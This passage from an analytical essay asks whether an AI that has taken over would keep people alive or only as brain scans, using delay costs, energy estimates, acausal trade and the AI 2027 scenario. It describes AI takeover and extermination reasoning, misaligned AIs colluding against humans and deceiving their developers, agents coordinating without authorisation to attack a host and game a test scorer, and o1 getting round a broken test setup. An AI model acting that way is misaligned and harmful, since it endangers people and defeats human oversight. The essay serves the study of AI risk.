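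Greenblatt answered that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He would call the peaches and apples case a "slight preference", whereas by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a small amount when the decision comes up, and to keep giving up the same share after learning that one has far more than expected. He agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare people, who happened to be using the matter first. But he pointed out that humans often care about other things, and that even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

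Another objection was that this assumes the AI would share a human weakness called scope insensitivity, the habit of reacting in much the same way to small and enormous quantities. A superintelligence would probably lose the habit because it would damage its reasoning about everything else. The objection is a good one if the AI can't tell one galaxy from a billion, but it is weaker if the AI follows a rule about how to treat people who already exist, since someone could refuse to kill for a galaxy while knowing exactly how big it is.

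A later commenter on the Redwood Research notes raised a different difficulty. An AI that picks up slight concern for humans may also pick up slight concern for a vast number of other things, and it can't give a billionth of its resources to more than a billion of them. If there were a trillion, most would have to get less or nothing, and humans would need some claim that the others lacked. They might have one, since people feature so heavily in the data that AIs learn from.

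The dispute also bears on whether the AI would keep bodies or copies. By Greenblatt's figures, a fixed share of one billionth of available resources would be enough for either. An AI that weighs every use of resources against the best alternative is more likely to keep whatever needs fewer resources, so it might keep uploads in cases where it would not keep living people. Storing uploads without running them takes even less. One commenter therefore thought the AI would leave them paused, perhaps forever, which would amount to killing them. Greenblatt agreed that never running an upload counts as a death, but he expected at least some to run, because running them would take so few resources that any motive at all would be enough.

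That is plausible if the AI made the copies out of concern for the people in them. But an AI with only a vague wish for humans might satisfy it with something that takes fewer resources than any upload. Another commenter compared this to people who want a pet but are sometimes content with a plush toy.

### A goal carried out to the letter

The AI may devote all its resources to people in cases of perverse instantiation, such as Bostrom's example of an endlessly repeated minute of bliss. Suppose its makers tell it to keep every person in existence and satisfied. They seem to have been careful, since this instruction rules out both killing people and keeping them alive in misery.

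Living people make this goal harder to meet because they have accidents and want things that other people also want. If the AI uploads everyone, it can restore a lost person from a backup. Uploading alone doesn't make anyone satisfied, since a faithful copy has all the grievances of the original, but once people are software, the AI can alter those grievances directly. Grace (2014) makes a similar point about an AI's own inner states in *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on these failures. Animals generally have to do things in the outside world to feel better, while an AI with enough access to itself can change how it feels, and uploading would give it that kind of access to people too.

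| What the AI keeps | Is every person in existence? | Is every person satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Until something kills them | Rarely all at once |
| Faithful running copies | Yes, with backups | No more than before |
| Edited running copies | Yes, if an edited person is still the same person | Yes, for as long as the AI likes |
| Stored copies | Yes, if a file is a person | Only if it is enough to have no complaints |

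The AI would probably choose edited running copies, unless its makers had defined satisfaction so loosely that a stored file could count as satisfied. It would then have a reason to keep editing, because memories, senses and curiosity all take computing power and any of them might make someone unhappy. It could remove them until what was left barely counted as that person. It would also have a reason to prevent births, since each new child would be another person to keep satisfied.

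The AI's makers could try to close these gaps in advance. If they forbade editing the copies, the AI might put each one in a private simulated world where nothing ever contradicted it. If they forbade that too, the AI might run each copy for one pleasant second per century. Grace's summary includes the general warning that a goal can look good to us and still have perverse instantiations that nobody has noticed.

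The AI also might not stop once everyone was satisfied. Bostrom describes a related failure called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After making what appear to be ten, it can still gain by becoming more certain of the count. An AI looking after eight billion satisfied uploads could always add another set of backups, or more machines to check that the uploads were still satisfied. It would therefore want running copies to meet the goal and stored copies to replace any that were lost, and any living bodies would be using materials it could put into both.

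A superintelligence would surely understand that its makers had meant something else, but that wouldn't help if it had no wish to do what they meant. A more serious problem with the example is that developers train modern AIs rather than giving them a sentence to obey, and can't be sure what goals the training produces. The nearest modern equivalent is an AI that learned to seek something that accompanied good behaviour in training, such as human approval.

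Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research include the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He thinks such outcomes are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up valuing something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. The AI in *AI 2027* gets its approval from creatures it bioengineered for the purpose, so it must have kept people's brain scans for some other reason.

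### People as records

One reason the story gives is to study people. An AI could find people informative without liking them, and one commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares had ignored the usefulness of humans for "trade and science". Soares thought an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but that motive requires other minds to trade with. Even without them, an AI could have reason to study people, because human brains contain a great deal that nobody has written down and belong to the only species known to have built an AI.

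An AI might also reasonably scan people before it covers the Earth in machinery, even if it is unsure what it will later want to know. The scans would still be available when a question came up, but by then the brains would have decayed.

But curiosity is a poor reason to scan everyone. Brains have a lot in common, and the eight-billionth would probably add little to what the AI had learned from the others. It might learn most of what it could about human minds in general by scanning a million people, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Their compressed images would take up about an eight-thousandth of the space needed for everyone's. An AI would scan the rest only if it wanted a complete collection, or if the extra storage mattered so little that choosing a sample wasn't worth the trouble.

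Stored copies would be enough for much of this work. If some memories can be read from a preserved brain, as many neuroscientists suspect, the AI could read them without running a copy of the person. It would have to run a copy to find out how the person would react to something new. An upload would be an ideal experimental subject, because the AI could start it a thousand times from the same moment, change one detail each time and delete the copies afterwards.

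Bostrom called this mind crime, which the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as mistreating computational processes that matter morally. Grace's summary describes almost the same case, in which an AI simulates people to learn about human psychology and then destroys them. If the copies are conscious, an AI acting only out of curiosity could create and destroy far more minds than there have ever been people.

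A careful superintelligence would have a reason to study some people alive before scanning them, because recordings from a working brain would help it interpret the scan of that brain. After that, living people would become less valuable as records each year. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes suggested that someone with a purely intellectual interest in humanity might prefer a copy in stasis to a population that had kept changing for millions of years in poor conditions.

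For the same reason, a curious AI would be less inclined to edit the people it kept than an AI that was slightly fond of them. It might alter working copies in experiments, but changing the master copy would spoil the record. Of all these motives, curiosity could produce the most faithful copies, though the AI might never run them except as test subjects.

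## Why it might not keep the bodies

An AI that wants information about people, or wants to satisfy the wording of a goal, can use copies for either purpose. It could kill people without having a separate motive to do so, because its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. People would then survive only if the AI made an effort to protect them. Whether it keeps only the copies depends largely on how much more effort it would take to keep the bodies too.

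### How people would die

Heat is probably the most serious danger. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. If that energy comes from fusion or from collectors in space, it adds to the heat the Earth already gets from the Sun. Christiano argued in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* that the by-products of rapid industrial growth were a much more important and plausible threat than an AI blocking out the Sun.

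The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times humanity's energy use. An industry that started with humanity's present energy use would match the absorbed sunlight after twelve or thirteen doublings, and the planet would then have to shed twice as much heat as it does now. On the simplest estimate, in which temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat shed, the average surface temperature would climb from 15 °C to about 70 °C. Water vapour would trap still more heat.

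Soares's post focuses more on fuel. He recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it, though he warned that he hadn't checked the figure for years. Even if he is right, all life on Earth holds less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. An AI might burn forests in its first months, before it has many collectors in space, but it would gain very little from burning them later.

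A superintelligent AI could also take the sunlight. Soares imagines one surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all of its output, and leaving the Earth to freeze. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap for the Earth would take only 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and argues that being able to spare such a small share is not in itself a reason to give it up.

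People couldn't count on buying the sunlight back, either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. To buy back the Earth's sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could.

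An AI with modest goals might leave most of the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such an AI, because they train their systems to persist at hard problems. He cites OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. When the target in a hacking test failed to start, o1 found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. That task was far smaller than enclosing a star, and his commercial argument is more convincing: if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another.

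Soares's last reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all. Another commenter on his post replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using about as many resources as it takes to feed them. This is a good answer if the AI's power is already secure, but a much weaker one if the AI is still vulnerable. The AI could also remove the threat by replacing people with copies, because a stored copy can't build anything and a running copy has access only to what the AI's computers allow.

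An AI could not do any of this without endangering itself until it no longer needed human workers. If it killed everyone too early, it would lose the people who repair its power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

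### What delay costs

By Greenblatt's figures, keeping people as uploads would use perhaps a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and keeping them alive in shelters would use somewhat more. In his notes for Redwood Research, he adds a third option, preserving the Earth as a place to live, which would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth.

These losses come mostly from delay. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains that space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that left the Earth today could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year that limit shrinks by about one light year, and on average about three more galaxies pass out of reach forever. If an AI launches its probes a month late, a probe bound for a galaxy near the limit will never arrive.

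The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so when the radius shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year, the volume shrinks by three times that share, or about one part in 5.5 billion. An earlier book, *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), rounds the loss to one part in five billion and concludes that humanity has little reason to rush. The same reasoning applies to an AI if it cares about the share it loses rather than the number of galaxies. If it delayed by a month, it would lose a quarter of a galaxy on average, or billions of stars.

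Greenblatt also estimated the delays. Gathering people into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. Sparing the Earth would probably delay it by less than a year, and by less than three years at most. Ord's rate converts these delays into shares, and Greenblatt's trillionth for uploads into a delay.

| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
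| The Earth | 1 to 3 years | 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| Living people in shelters | 1 month | 1.7 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| Uploads only | 44 hours | 10<sup>-12</sup> |

Letting sunlight through to the Earth would hardly add to the AI's delay. According to *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on travel between galaxies, about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start colonising the whole reachable universe. If the AI left a gap for the Earth's sunlight, it would need about ten microseconds longer to collect that energy. The delay comes from holding back industry on the Earth while people are still exposed to it. Greenblatt estimates that after the probes have left, giving people a whole star would use less than 10<sup>-20</sup> of the total resources.

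All of this depends on current cosmology. Ord warns that the limits would need to be recalculated if the expansion of space is not accelerating. Distant galaxies might then stay within reach for much longer, and an AI would lose even less by waiting.

### The gap between copies and bodies

An AI acting out of concern for people would keep copies and no bodies only if it were willing to give up enough resources to store the copies but not enough to keep the bodies alive. On the figures in the table, an AI willing to give up less than a trillionth of its resources would save nobody. One willing to give up between one and seventeen trillionths would keep uploads but not build shelters. One willing to give up a billionth, which Greenblatt would still call slight caring, could spare the whole Earth.

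The gap is therefore a factor of about seventeen, if uploading everyone delays the AI by only 44 hours. In an earlier discussion, however, Greenblatt called uploads "barely cheaper" than living people once an AI's power is secure, and put the difference at anywhere from nothing to a factor of a thousand. A commenter on his notes for Redwood Research found even a thousandfold difference implausibly small. Keeping people alive means supporting them and their descendants indefinitely, whereas the AI could store scans and run them only if somebody wanted them.

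Greenblatt replied that the long-term upkeep was negligible next to the initial delay. To shelter people, the AI has to round them up, and to upload them it also has to scan them before they die. He expected both options to cause similar delays, and the commenter accepted that the initial delay was the main question.

Greenblatt's comment is more persuasive than the one-trillionth figure in his notes. Whether the AI uploads people or shelters them, most of the work is reaching eight billion people, many of whom will hide or resist. It can also build the shelters in advance without slowing anything else down. If uploading and sheltering each take a month, keeping the bodies adds no delay, and any AI that cares enough to upload people would care enough to keep them alive.

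Copying people would probably still take less effort than keeping their bodies alive, because an AI in a hurry could preserve each brain where it found the person and scan it later. Nobody would have to be moved, fed or supplied with air. Most people would regard this as murder, so an AI that cared about their wishes might not do it, but one that wanted only the information in their brains would have no such objection.

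The commenter also doubted that an AI would care specifically about keeping people physically alive. An AI willing to use extra resources for that would presumably also want them to live well, and people might have better lives in a simulation than in a bare shelter. Greenblatt thought it would be quite natural for an AI to avoid uploading people who considered it death, given how little more it would take to keep their bodies. This disagreement is about what the AI would care about, so no estimate of the delay can settle it.

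Another of Greenblatt's exceptions could favour copies. He points out that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that take few resources and are mostly unrelated to the rest of their work, and an AI might never get around to saving people for the same reason. An AI that barely cared about people would find it easier to finish a single round of scanning than to run shelters for as long as humanity lasts, because people in shelters would go on having children, falling ill and trying to leave, all of which would need its attention.

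One commenter objected that bodies also use matter that could be put to other uses. He assumed that a kilogram of very advanced computer could perform 10<sup>35</sup> operations per second, and that a person living in minimal comfort would need about eight tonnes of material. On those assumptions, the material needed to keep one person alive could instead perform about 10<sup>39</sup> operations every second, as many as all of today's computers could perform in three billion years. But the material for eight billion people would be only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. The objection holds for an AI that puts every kilogram to its best use, and such an AI would have little reason to run uploads either.

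A different commenter noted that an AI that cared about whales or chimpanzees as much as it cared about humans would need far more resources to meet its obligations. It couldn't easily put ecosystems in shelters, so it would have to preserve much of the Earth or make do with copies of the animals as well.

### An impatient AI

Ord's figures apply to an AI that values a galaxy just as much whether it gets there early or late. Other AIs might want results soon, and for them the main loss from a month's delay would be getting those results a month later. Greenblatt says that slight concern for people would no longer protect them if a month's delay deprived the AI of much more than a millionth of what it wanted. An AI would reach that point if it valued results about 0.001% less for each year it had to wait.

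Suppose an AI discounts the future by 1 percent a year, which would be patient for a business. A month's delay then loses it about one part in 1,200 of everything it wants, some fifty million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. A 44-hour delay loses it about one part in 20,000. The first loss is still about seventeen times the second, but the AI now has to care quite a lot about people before it will save any of them. If it were willing to give up one ten-thousandth of everything it wanted, it would make copies but let the bodies die, because the month's delay would lose it more than that. A perfectly patient AI with the same concern for people would readily spare the whole Earth.

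Impatience is therefore one of the better explanations for why an AI would keep copies of people but not their bodies. The AI might be in a hurry to use the Earth itself. Christiano suggested that it might particularly want to turn the planet into a giant datacentre, in which case people would be occupying something it valued far more than a distant galaxy. An AI that feared a rival would also have reason to hurry, even if it was patient about everything else.

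But very impatient AIs may be less likely to take over. Greenblatt observes that much of what such an AI wants could lose its value before the takeover is finished, and that the AI would be more willing to accept a deal from humans in the meantime. The scenario best fits an AI that is patient enough to spend several years planning a takeover but unwilling to wait another month at the end.

Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* behaves roughly like this. Greenblatt remarks that by the time it killed people, killing them barely improved its chances of taking over. It seems to have done so to free up space. It later stored their brains, so it must have had robots that could reach most of them, which makes it harder to explain its failure to build shelters by the resources that shelters would have required.

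### The energy of a body and an upload

A living human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity could run on about 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky notes. Bodies also need air, warmth, medicine and food. If the total were 10 kilowatts per person, roughly what an American uses now, eight billion people would need 80 terawatts, about four times humanity's present energy use.

An upload would currently need far more power. Running one at Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 (single neurons and their synapses) would take 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which would have required a little over a megawatt on the standard AI chips of 2023. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> sixteen-bit operations per second and draws around 130 kilowatts. One upload would need between five and six of these racks, or about 0.7 megawatts.

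Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the chips are always busy. Holding the copy's 8,000 terabytes in the chips' own fast memory would also take about 600 such racks. The brain-sized simulation by Lu and colleagues suggests a much higher figure. It used 14,000 processors, and if each drew 300 watts, running the simulation in real time, about a hundred times faster, would have taken several hundred megawatts.

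If an upload needs 0.7 megawatts, the lower figure, computers would have to become about 70 times more efficient, reaching 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule, before an upload used less energy than a body with its habitat. To match a body alone, they would need to reach 10<sup>16</sup> operations per joule, about 7,000 times better than today.

| How the AI keeps people | Power per person | Power for eight billion | Share of the Sun's output |
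|---|---|---|---|
| Body alone | 100 W | 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> W | 2 × 10<sup>-15</sup> |
| Body with habitat | 10 kW | 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> W | 2 × 10<sup>-13</sup> |
| Level 4 upload, 2026 chips | 0.7 MW | 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> W | 1.5 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| Level 4 upload, 10<sup>16</sup> operations per joule | 100 W | 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> W | 2 × 10<sup>-15</sup> |

All these amounts are trivial for an AI that controls the Sun. Even on today's chips, running everyone would take less than one 50-billionth of the Sun's output. Energy matters more early on, while the AI still depends on power stations on Earth. Running everyone on 2026 chips would take nearly 300 times as much energy as humanity now uses, so leaving people in their bodies would take much less energy. If the AI had already decided to copy them, it would have good reason to store the copies and wait for better computers.

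It is less certain that uploads would eventually use less energy. The laws of physics require at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules to erase a bit of information at room temperature. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, a computer could perform at most about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per joule. A level 4 upload would then need at least about 3 watts. A level 5 upload, which requires ten thousand times as much computation, would need at least about 30 kilowatts, three times as much as the body and its habitat. Nobody knows how much detail an upload needs, so nobody can yet say whether it would use less energy than the body and its habitat.

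A better design could get around this limit. The brain needs only about 20 watts, so a machine organised more like a brain might need as little, and computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less than the minimum. The AI could also run its computers somewhere cold, because the minimum falls in proportion to temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the level 5 upload would need about 300 watts, not counting cooling.

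The universe will get much colder than that. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic suggest that we see no ancient alien civilisations because they may be dormant until the cold lets a joule power perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> times more computation. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible might likewise claim distant galaxies quickly but leave most of their energy unused for a very long time. It could keep people as stored copies until then, but living bodies would each need their 100 watts in the meantime.

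## The role of communication between AIs

People who expect a future like this often say that the AIs will coordinate, which can mean three things. AIs on Earth might agree on a common plan, digital minds might share what they know much faster than people can, or an AI might trade with distant civilisations. A single AI with no rivals could kill everyone and scan their brains without any of these. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares doubted there would be long fights over resources, because he suspected that one AI could gain a decisive lead. But agreement, fast communication and trade could each change an AI's reasons for wanting copies or keeping bodies.

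### How Consensus-1 comes about

In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, understands in early 2028 what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same if it had the chance. Both systems are misaligned, in somewhat different ways, and they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying new weapons. The generals put aside their doubts about taking people out of the loop, and both countries arm themselves heavily.

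In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. They prefer a deal to fighting each other, and Consensus-1 serves a compromise between their goals. The two governments mistakenly believe that it will want both countries to flourish, and international monitors watch as each side replaces its old AI.

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain why neither AI has to trust the other. If each side started with 100 units of strength, and one broke the agreement when the new system was running 30 percent of the machines in each country, the traitor would have 70 units against 130. It would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure run by the new system as well as all of its rival's. Either side could hide a datacentre, but the new system would search for it. The protection is weak at the start, when the balance might be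 99 against 101, but a traitor would then be no better off than if it had attacked before the deal.

The plan works only if the AIs can build a successor that reliably wants what they designed it to want. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this impossible today but expect it to be easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences. If the AIs had not solved alignment, they would be taking the same risk in building Consensus-1 that people took in building them.

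The simplest way to merge two AIs' goals is to give the successor a weighted sum of them, *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*, where *w* reflects the first AI's bargaining strength. If either AI cared slightly about people, the successor would too. If one AI would give up a billionth of all resources for people and the merger halved that amount, the remainder would still be far more than shelters require on Greenblatt's figures. Agreement between AIs could therefore make human bodies safer, because only one of the AIs has to want them kept. Consensus-1 kills people anyway, so presumably neither of the AIs that merged to form it cared enough to bargain for them.

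### Whether AIs could trust each other

One reason to expect such deals is that programs, unlike people, can read each other's code. A simple program could cooperate if the other program's code was identical to its own and betray it otherwise. Two copies of this program could safely cooperate even in a game played only once, where each player would normally do better by betraying the other. But a single different character would prevent cooperation, and AIs from rival companies would differ by far more than that. A more flexible program could cooperate if it found a proof that the other would too. But nobody can yet prove much of interest about what a large neural network will do, and an AI would also have to check that the code it was reading was the code actually running.

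AIs with different owners may be unable to examine each other, because companies guard their models closely. A company's own staff, however, can examine its AI with every tool they have. Anything that let two AIs verify each other's intentions would probably help their overseers too. Even if an AI plotted with another by email, it would have to make sure that its correspondent was not a person pretending to be an AI.

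This is a good reason to doubt that early AIs would collude across companies. It is weaker if the AIs make the important discoveries first and hide them. Agent-4 does this in the alternative "slowdown" ending, where it has mostly worked out how to interpret neural networks and keeps the methods for itself. OpenBrain catches it by cutting communication between Agent-4's copies. Half a million of them lose their shared memory and have to send each other messages in English. When researchers question isolated copies, the copies all claim that the methods are too complicated for humans, but their answers to follow-up questions contradict each other. The company then shuts Agent-4 down.

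AI agents have acted together without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hacking test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans."

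That is very different from agreeing on humanity's fate. Most of the activity came from a single model, and the agents shared the aim of getting a passing score, so they had little to bargain over, whereas Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 had to settle a conflict between different goals.

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that even very capable AIs could end up fighting. War is wasteful, so afterwards both sides can see a settlement that would have left them better off. But an AI has to choose its strategy before it knows everything about its opponent.

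Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20. The first AI doesn't know whether the second is strong, with a 75 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 25 percent chance. A strong opponent could expect 60 units from a war and would refuse anything less, while a weak one could expect only 20. If the first AI offers 60, it avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the opponent is weak, but when the opponent is strong it has to fight and can expect only 20. The low offer is better on average whenever the chance that the opponent is weak is above one third, so in that case a perfectly rational AI would accept some risk of war.

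### Sharing knowledge faster than people can

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has often compared how people and digital models share what they learn. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information. A network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Thousands of copies of one model can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy has what all of them learned. If the model has a trillion weights, each exchange involves around a trillion numbers, at least ten billion times as much information as a sentence.

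People can't share what they learn by copying synapse strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher has to describe things in words while the student's brain makes its own adjustments. Uploads of different people would still have different wiring, so nobody could simply average their synapse strengths. Averaging would be more likely to work for copies of a single upload, at least until their experiences had changed them too much.

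In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), a paper on how uploading might lead to group minds, Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola considered artificial connections between two or more brains. These might only improve communication, or they might merge the minds into one, like the reverse of a split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of a brain. One way to connect the brains would be through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. As the biological brain aged, the person's mind could gradually move onto the exocortex. People might also share memories without merging permanently.

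That could give people a reason to leave their brains behind, but it doesn't give an AI much reason to move them. Conversation would be a slow way for an AI to get everything in a person's head. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 model of a brain takes up 8,000 terabytes. At one 100-bit sentence every five seconds, saying that much aloud would take about 100 million years, even if people could put it all into words. Scanning would be faster, but only an AI that already wanted the information would do it. The AI could not add the scan to its own weights by averaging, because its network and the brain are wired very differently. Fast communication would be more useful for organising the millions of robots needed to collect the brains.

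### Selling scans to aliens

Soares thought it plausible that an AI would sell people's brain-states to aliens. The AI would scan everyone before or just after killing them, store the files, and wait until its expansion brought it into contact with another civilisation. If the aliens cared about people, or were just curious, they might offer the AI resources for the files. In a 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares stressed that humanity would not be a party to this trade, and that people would already have lost everything and would be relying on the aliens' competence and compassion.

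Greenblatt's estimate implies that a patient AI would lose only a trillionth of its resources by keeping uploads, so even a small chance of selling them could justify the scanning. If the AI thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a buyer, it would expect to gain as long as the buyer paid more than a billionth of the AI's resources.

The AI might have to wait a very long time for a sale to aliens. According to *AI 2027*, there are theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for fifty million light years beyond our galaxy. Even if both civilisations expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 25 million years. An AI that valued results just 0.001 percent less for each year of waiting would consider such a sale worthless. So impatience and the hope of a sale don't combine well as explanations for copies without bodies, because an AI too impatient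 to build shelters would also be too impatient to wait for a buyer.

A patient AI might still prefer digital copies because it wouldn't know what the buyers wanted. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that digital copies would appeal to the widest range of buyers. The AI could sell them to altruists, collectors, and aliens who wanted humans for a zoo. Buyers who wanted living people could reconstruct them, along with the solar system. The AI would lose only the few buyers who wanted the original people never to have stopped living.

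Greenblatt was less sure that such customers would be few. He thought much of the demand would come from aliens who wanted to satisfy people's actual preferences, and that most people would prefer not to be killed and scanned. He also thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered about as bad as death. Kind aliens would have another reason to insist on living people, because paying for scans of murdered people would reward other AIs for killing.

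Less kind buyers are also a danger, and so is extortion. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might threaten people to pressure someone who cares about them, and expects this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Stored copies would suit that purpose because the AI could run as many as it liked whenever it wanted to pressure a buyer.

### Trade without contact

An AI might be able to trade with aliens it never meets. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who never communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose an AI on Earth wants as many particle colliders as possible, a civilisation beyond its reach wants people to survive, and neither cares where in the universe this happens. They could trade as follows.

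1. The AI reasons that civilisations like this one probably exist, and works out what they want.
2. The civilisation reasons that AIs like this one probably exist, and works out what they want.
3. The civilisation decides to build colliders if it predicts that the AI would protect people in return.
4. The AI predicts this policy and protects people, because an AI that would refuse is one for which the civilisation would build nothing.

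Say that each favour takes 1 unit of resources and is worth 5 to the other side.

| | Civilisation builds colliders | Civilisation builds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **AI protects people** | AI gains 4, civilisation gains 4 | AI loses 1, civilisation gains 5 |
| **AI lets people die** | AI gains 5, civilisation loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever the civilisation does, the AI is 1 unit better off if it lets people die. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would therefore refuse to trade. But if the civilisation can predict the AI's choice, the AI might reason that its choice and the prediction will usually match. If the prediction is right with probability *p*, then on average the AI gets 5*p* − 1 by protecting people and 5(1 − *p*) by letting them die, so protecting them is better for it when *p* is above 0.6.

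Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would reason this way. DiGiovanni notes that an agent can do well by the standards of an acausal decision theory without acquiring more material resources, so competition would not necessarily favour such agents. Soares, who takes these theories seriously, warns against assuming that agents who follow them will be friendly to everyone, since they cooperate when it gets them more of what they want. Present-day humans also can't make such a deal with an AI. If the people deciding whether to release an AI can't tell whether it would keep its side, it gains nothing by being the kind that would.

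Simulations might work on an AI that rejected acausal reasoning. Christiano suggested that a surviving civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war, and reward the kind ones with real resources. If the reward were ten planets and sparing people meant giving up one, an AI would gain on average by being kind as long as it put the chance that it was in a simulation above one in eleven.

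Soares objects that a superintelligence would be almost certain that it was not in a simulation. The simulators would not know exactly which AIs arise in reality, so they would have to simulate an enormous range of possible AIs, and any particular one would hardly ever appear. A defender of the idea replies that the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one, as long as neither can tell which it is. The underlying disagreement is about how well a superintelligence could recognise a fake universe.

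### What trade might pay for

A commenter asked Greenblatt how much he expected AIs' slight concern for people to come from trade rather than kindness. He answered, "Maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic? Idk though." His idea of trade includes sales to aliens, acausal trade and simulations. He later estimated about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He estimated about a 75 percent chance that trade would motivate the same spending, if AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. By his figures, one ten-billionth of their resources would cover shelters but not the preservation of the whole Earth.

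Greenblatt has also defended a kind of insurance between civilisations. Civilisations that avoid an AI takeover would set aside a small share of their resources to pay the AIs that had taken over elsewhere. The payers might include humanity in other quantum branches where it avoided a takeover. In one illustration, each surviving civilisation gives up a millionth of its resources. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, about a billionth is available for each that falls. If the AI charges a thousand times what it spends on its human captives, those captives receive about a trillionth.

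By Greenblatt's estimates, a trillionth of resources would cover uploads but only about a seventeenth of the delay from building shelters. Insurance of this size could therefore lead an AI to keep digital copies of people but not their bodies. But the numbers are only illustrative. If one civilisation in ten survived, a hundred times as many resources would be available, and people could keep their bodies.

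Soares doubts that the payments would amount to much. Nearly all the civilisations in the pool might fail for the same reasons, and the survivors might not be able to work out which real civilisations had fallen. Other buyers might offer the AI more for something else. He argues that there are so many things to care about that he sees no reason why distant civilisations would pay for us rather than for giant gold obelisks. Even willing buyers might buy the wrong thing, such as freedom and a budget of wishes for everyone, granted in a way that many people would not survive.

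He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour trying to join a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at age ten. He argued that civilisations that don't yet know whether they will survive could benefit from an agreement to help the unlucky ones, and he thought more than one in a thousand would survive even if alignment turned out to be very hard.

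Greenblatt responds well to the worry that nobody would want us in the insurance pool, but he gives less reason to think that the survivors could find us or that their payments would beat competing offers. The commenter who had asked him about trade put the chance that trade would let people straightforwardly survive below 10 percent, partly because different buyers would want different things. Soares expected nearby aliens buying stored brain-states, or a coalition acting out of kindness, to matter more than insurance.

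If trade never happens, an AI could still make copies of human minds for study or because of its own goals. But it would lose one of the few reasons it might have to prefer copies to living people.

### AIs that race each other

If AIs can't agree, people may lose both their bodies and any chance of being copied. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner barely increases the AIs' total resources, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

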